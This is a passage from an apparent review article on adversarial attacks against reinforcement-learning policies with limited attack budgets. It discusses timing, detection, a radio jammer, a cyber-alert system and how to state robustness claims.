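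Liu and colleagues tested Protected against random perturbations of increasing size. Its return fell more slowly than that of two older defences, except on Hopper, where all three had nearly equal returns at the largest sizes.

Changing the adversary's method can matter more than changing its strength. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained most of their adversaries to apply a fixed change to each machine's reward, but they also trained adaptive ones that took the agent's earlier actions into account. An AT-DPT agent trained against fixed changes had a regret of 22.8 against them but 88.1 against an adaptive adversary, which was not clearly better than ordinary DPT's 97.9. Training against adaptive adversaries reduced this to 37.1, but the agent's average regret without an attack was then 21.3, compared with 12.1 for DPT.

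## When does a weaker threat model support a claim of robustness in practice?

A driving policy that survives three attacks per trip in simulation may still crash on the road if a real adversary can attack more often. Researchers who study limited adversaries argue that such a limit is realistic because the adversary may have access only briefly, may need too long to compute each perturbation, or may attack rarely to avoid notice. Some also argue that preparing a policy for constant attack lowers return too much, even if such an attack is possible.

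### Brief access

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, note that attacking at every time step remains difficult in the physical world. Krish and Rahmati similarly doubt that an attacker could manipulate an agent at arbitrary times. Qu and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. It may act some time after it receives its data, and an attacker could tamper with the data in between.

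All of this is plausible, but none of the papers measured how much access a real attacker would have. Someone who interferes with a camera from the roadside may have five seconds, while someone who has altered the camera's software can attack at every step. In the sepsis example, the delay recurs with every treatment decision, so it gives the attacker regular opportunities and doesn't limit the number of attacks.

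An attacker with brief access may also be able to attack many times. A policy that makes ten decisions per second makes 50 in five seconds, and the roadside attacker might falsify the input to all of them. A test with five freely timed attacks wouldn't cover this case. The matching threat model allows attacks on about 50 consecutive steps, starting when the car comes within range.

### Time to compute a perturbation

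Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that an attack is too slow for real use if it takes longer than the gap between two observations. Attacking only every tenth step doesn't solve this if one perturbation takes several seconds. They timed five attacks on Pong, which runs at 60 frames per second. At that speed, the adversary has about 16 milliseconds to compute a perturbation, after allowing for the victim's response time.

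| Attack | Preparation before the game | Time needed during the game |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 1.3–2.1 ms |
| OSFW | None | 5.3–7.2 s |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3–7.2 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-S | 11–42 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-O | 56–138 s | 0.027 ms |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a new perturbation for each input. The last three attacks instead use a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the victim's action on most inputs. The adversary records one episode, computes the pattern on a copy of the victim's network, and then only has to add it to each new frame. With an ε of 0.01, these attacks removed all or nearly all of each player's return in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, except for one Freeway player.

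FGSM is also fast enough, but it would require the adversary to rewrite the victim's memory. The victim acts on its four most recent frames, and by the time FGSM has computed a perturbation for all four, the victim has already stored the earlier ones. A pattern computed in advance avoids this problem because the adversary can add it to each frame as it arrives.

Only OSFW was too slow, but its delay doesn't limit the number of attacks. It computes one pattern from the first frames of an episode and reuses it for the rest, so slow computation only delays the start of the attack.

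Given these timings, the argument from computation largely fails, at least for an adversary with a copy of the network. But these universal perturbations are untargeted, and an adversary that wants to cause a particular wrong turn at a particular corner may still have to compute a perturbation on the spot. Computing time therefore restricts which perturbations an adversary can use more than how many, and faster hardware weakens that restriction.

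### Avoiding notice

Qu and colleagues describe their attacks on a few pixels in a few frames as practically imperceptible, and Schott and colleagues give stealth as one reason to attack less often. Neither group tested a detector. Other researchers have tested detectors, but their tests don't show how detection depends on the attack rate.

The detector by Lin, Liu and colleagues predicts the current video frame from earlier frames and actions. It flags an attack if the policy would act very differently on the predicted frame than on the frame it received. In five Atari games, it compared well with three detectors designed for single images. But all the accuracy measurements used an adversary that didn't know about the detector and had a 50% chance of attacking at each step.

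Tekgul and Marchal built a detector that monitors actions instead of images. It learns how likely each action is to follow the one before, and raises an alarm when this pattern changes. In Pong it caught every attack without a false alarm. They designed it for attacks that continue throughout an episode. They expect less frequent attacks to be harder to detect and less effective, but they did not measure either.

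Whether an attack is detected also depends on how the adversary alters the observation. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, two detectors mostly caught more than 70% of the observations altered by simple methods such as FGSM, but far fewer of those altered by more sophisticated methods. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) found that automated methods or human inspection could detect existing attacks on observations. They then trained attacks under a limit on statistical detectability, and these were harder for both automated detectors and the participants in a small study to detect. A limit on the number of attacks is at best a rough substitute for a limit on detectability.

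The most direct result on attack frequency is theoretical. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) consider an attacker who cuts an agent off from its environment and feeds it false states. The agent has already learned what return to expect from each action, so it can check the rewards and states it observes against those expectations. An attack shifts the average discrepancy in proportion to the share of time under attack. To be sure of detecting an attack half as frequent, the agent therefore needs estimates twice as accurate. This takes four times as much training data if the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data.

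This guarantee holds only as the observation period grows without limit. Over that period, the share of time in which an adversary with a fixed number of attacks is attacking shrinks toward zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Rani and Franceschetti's simulations vary how long the agent and the attacker learn, but not how often the attacker interferes.

Another reason to expect rare attacks to be harder to notice is that false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a detector flags 70% of altered images and 1% of normal ones. In a 1,000-step episode with 500 attacks, it raises about 350 correct alarms and 5 false ones. With 3 attacks, it raises about 2 correct alarms and 10 false ones.

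The idea that rare attacks are stealthier is therefore plausible, but none of these studies measured detection across a range of attack rates. Even if it is true, a real adversary might not attack rarely, because it might not mind being noticed. Detection also protects the victim only if it can respond in time. A Pong player can suspend the game when the alarm sounds, which is how Tekgul and Marchal's player avoided losing any games, but an alarm doesn't help a racing car that crashes after a single attack. Where detection does trigger a safe response in time, the detector is what limits the adversary, so any test used to support a claim of robustness should include it.

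### The cost of preparing for constant attack

According to Schott and colleagues, frequent attacks during training can make an agent fit the attacked environment at the expense of its normal performance, while infrequent attacks may not make it resilient. They suggest starting with a low attack frequency and raising it as the agent improves.

Tekgul and Marchal's tests of the regularised player SA-DQN give an idea of how much a defence lowers the score when there is no attack. In Freeway, SA-DQN scored 30 without attacks, compared with 34 for the undefended player. With an ε of 0.01, it still scored 30 under all five attacks, while the undefended player scored between 0 and 4. SA-DQN therefore has the better average if more than about one game in eight is under attack. In Pong, both players scored a perfect 21 without attacks. SA-DQN withstood every attack at an ε of 0.01 but lost nearly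 every game at 0.02.

This argument can justify deploying a less cautious policy, but it doesn't establish what an adversary can do. If one game in twenty is attacked, the undefended Freeway player has a higher average return than the defended one, but it still fails in almost every attacked game. Average return is also a poor basis for choosing a policy when a single failure could kill someone.

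### A jammer with a power budget

In some applications, the limit comes from the adversary's equipment. *Adversarial jamming attacks and defense strategies via adaptive deep reinforcement learning* studies a radio that selects one of 16 channels in each time slot, when only two are usable. The jammer can block one channel per slot and has to guess which one the radio will select. Both use reinforcement learning. Without jamming, the radio finds a usable channel in more than 85% of slots. A jammer without a power budget reduces this to about 14%.

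With a power budget, the jammer attacks only when its confidence in its guess exceeds a threshold. It adjusts this threshold after each period of, for example, 1,000 slots. At a cap of 30%, the accuracy was 34.6%, so the jammer did about 70% of the damage with less than a third of the power.

A jam can directly spoil only the slot it occurs in. If the radio had otherwise behaved as before, jamming 30% of slots would have left its accuracy at 55% or higher. The other 20 points or so of the drop probably come from the jams' effect on later choices, because the radio chooses channels based on its recent results and keeps learning from them.

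Each jam uses power, so some limit is realistic. But the researchers chose the 30% limit because higher rates did little further damage in their results. A jammer with a larger battery could exceed it.

The jammer also didn't time its attacks as well as it could have. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that the jammer used more of its allowance, the radio's accuracy went up. A jammer with ideal timing would have skipped any attacks that helped the radio.

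The researchers tested defences against a jammer with no power budget, which they regarded as the worst case. In the best defence, the radio trains its own imitation of the jammer to predict which channel the real one will block, and this restored accuracy to about 90%. The experiments with a power budget showed how little power it takes to disrupt an undefended radio, but they did not test the defences.

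### A cyber-alert system with limited staff

In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) worked with the US Army Research Laboratory to test a system for managing alerts at a security centre. About 1,919 alerts arrive each hour, and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920. A learned policy decides each hour how many extra inspections to order, up to a total of 28,800 in two weeks. The centre considers an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable.

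The attacker sends extra alerts to create a backlog. Its budget limits the total number of alerts but not the number of hours in which it can attack. Shah and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against the fixed defence, and let it see the backlog and the defender's remaining inspections. They ran each test 500 times.

| Attacker's total budget | Other limits | Average wait |
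|---|---|---|
| 28,800 alerts | About 2,057 a day, in batches of 60 | Never above 2 hours |
| 28,800 alerts | Batches of 60 | Never above 3 hours, and at most 2 in 97% of hours |
| 31,680 alerts | About 2,262 a day, in batches of 60 | Above 4 hours in 22% of hours |
| 28,800 alerts | Same daily limit as the first test, in batches of 30 | Above 4 hours in 12% of hours |

An attacker that had to send alerts in batches of 60 needed a budget 10% larger than the defender's to cause an unacceptable backlog; an equal budget wasn't enough. A simple rule helps explain the difference. Whenever the backlog exceeds a chosen level, the defender orders just enough extra inspections to bring it back down. Each extra alert uses up one extra inspection, so with equal budgets the defender can't run out before the attacker. Shah and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for this rule, assuming the regular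 analysts work at a constant rate. In the tests, the learned policy did better than the rule.

They also prove that, against any defender, an attacker with 4,800 more alerts than the defender has inspections can almost certainly build a backlog of about 4,200 alerts in 14 hours. A four-hour wait corresponds to a slightly larger backlog of 4,350.

The batch size matters because the defender has to order inspections in blocks of 60. The attacker's batches were also 60 in the original model, but Shah and colleagues let the attacker send 30 alerts at a time. If the defender ordered 60 inspections for every batch of 30, the attacker could exhaust the defender's budget with 14,400 alerts and have another 14,400 left. The defence had survived a strong attacker only because the original model ruled out attacks that a real adversary could easily make.

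Retraining the defence on the new attack largely fixed the problem. The average wait was at most two hours in 95% of hours, and smaller batches did no better.

The staffing budget in this case is real, but nothing about the centre limits an attacker to the same number. The tests show how much capacity the defender needs for a given number of extra alerts. Whether the system is secure depends on how many alerts a real attacker could generate.

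### Objections to a fixed budget

Robustness under a per-episode attack budget is weak evidence of robustness over a long deployment. If a car crashes in 1% of trips when an adversary attacks up to three times per trip, at least one crash is almost certain over 1,000 attacked trips. To keep the chance of any crash over those trips below 1%, the crash rate would have to be about one in 100,000. With 95% confidence, 500 tests without a crash would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

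The period over which a budget applies also matters. An average of three attacks per trip allows 30 attacks in every tenth trip and none in the other nine. In the alert tests, when Shah and colleagues removed the daily limit but kept the same two-week total, the longest waits rose from under two hours to between two and three. Researchers can address this problem by stating the period and the expected number of attacked episodes in their claim.

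Researchers also often choose budgets for convenience. Belaire and colleagues attacked only some steps because too many critical failures would have made their comparison less useful, and the jammer's 30% came from a bend in a curve. An arbitrary budget does little harm if the results cover a wide range of budgets. *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested its defence, MLAH, against periodic attacks at intervals from 10,000 steps down to 2. The agent's rewards fell once the interval was below 250 steps. Testing only at 10,000 steps would have made the defence look much more robust.

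An adversary may also gain better access after deployment. The roadside attacker might later find a way into the car's software, and the policy would then face an untested threat model. Every threat model can go out of date. An every-step adversary with an ε of 0.01 has no limit on its number of attacks, but a real adversary might exceed the limit on size, as the Pong results at 0.02 show. This makes the results just beyond the budget more important. The delivery robot that was guaranteed a return of 18 against one attack could get −26 against two. A policy that loses only a little return with each additional attack is much safer if the estimate of the adversary's budget is wrong.

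The formula of Mannor and colleagues covers only independent random faults, so a budget for a deliberate adversary needs to be based on a physical limit or one that the defender can enforce, such as a maximum number of messages per hour from each source.

### Successful and failed attacks as evidence

Qu and colleagues set tight limits on the adversary to find out how little it takes to fool a policy. Since a stronger adversary can do everything a weaker one can, any stronger adversary could do at least as much damage as their attack did in Breakout, even if that attack was poorly designed. The main reservation is whether a real adversary would have the access that the attack used.

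A failed attack is better evidence of robustness when the attack is good at finding weaknesses. Suppose half of all policies have a serious weakness to three attacks. If the tester's attack finds the weakness 90% of the time, a policy that survives the test still has about a 9% chance of being vulnerable. If the attack finds it only 40% of the time, the chance is 37.5%. Neither result shows how the policy would do against four attacks.

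A failed attack therefore supports a claim of robustness only within the tested limits, and only if the attack was close to the best possible. In a small problem, the tester can check this with the exact recursion. In a larger one, the tester can strengthen the attack until it stops improving, or compare the damage with a proven upper bound. The cyber-alert system shows that a well-trained attack isn't enough if the threat model leaves out something a real adversary could do.

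### What a sound claim states

Anyone claiming robustness to a limited adversary should report what limits the adversary, the attack budget and the period it covers, who chooses when attacks occur, what the victim observes, how the tester optimised the attack, and the budget at which the policy fails. The jamming and cyber-alert studies report most of this.

| | Jammer | Cyber-alerts |
|---|---|---|
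| Source of the limit | Jamming power, with the value chosen from the results | None for the attacker, whose budget matches the defender's |
| Budget and period | 30% of slots, for example per 1,000 slots | 28,800 extra alerts in two weeks, in some tests with a daily limit |
| Who chooses the timing | The jammer | The attacker |
| What the victim observes | The result on its chosen channel | The backlog, the hours left and its own remaining inspections |
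| How the attack was optimised | Learned choice of channel, with a threshold for timing | Learned, with a full view of the defender's state |
| Where the policy breaks | Most of the damage occurs by 30%, without a defence | Between 28,800 and 31,680 alerts, or at 28,800 in smaller batches |

A robustness result for interference that the victim can observe, such as jamming, doesn't carry over to hidden changes in an image.

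Finding a policy's breaking point requires testing beyond the claimed attack budget. *Robust Gymnasium* found that both stronger and more frequent attacks reduced the performance of a PPO policy on a simulated four-legged robot, so a tester should state the perturbation size for each breaking point.

A sound claim for the retrained cyber-alert policy might read as follows. With 28,800 extra inspections in two weeks, the policy kept the average wait to two hours or less in 95% of hours. The attacker was trained, could see the defender's state, and could send up to 28,800 extra alerts, in batches of 30 and under a daily limit. With 33,600 alerts and no daily limit, an attacker could push the wait to nearly four hours whatever the policy did. Nobody has tested the retrained policy at attack budgets between those two.
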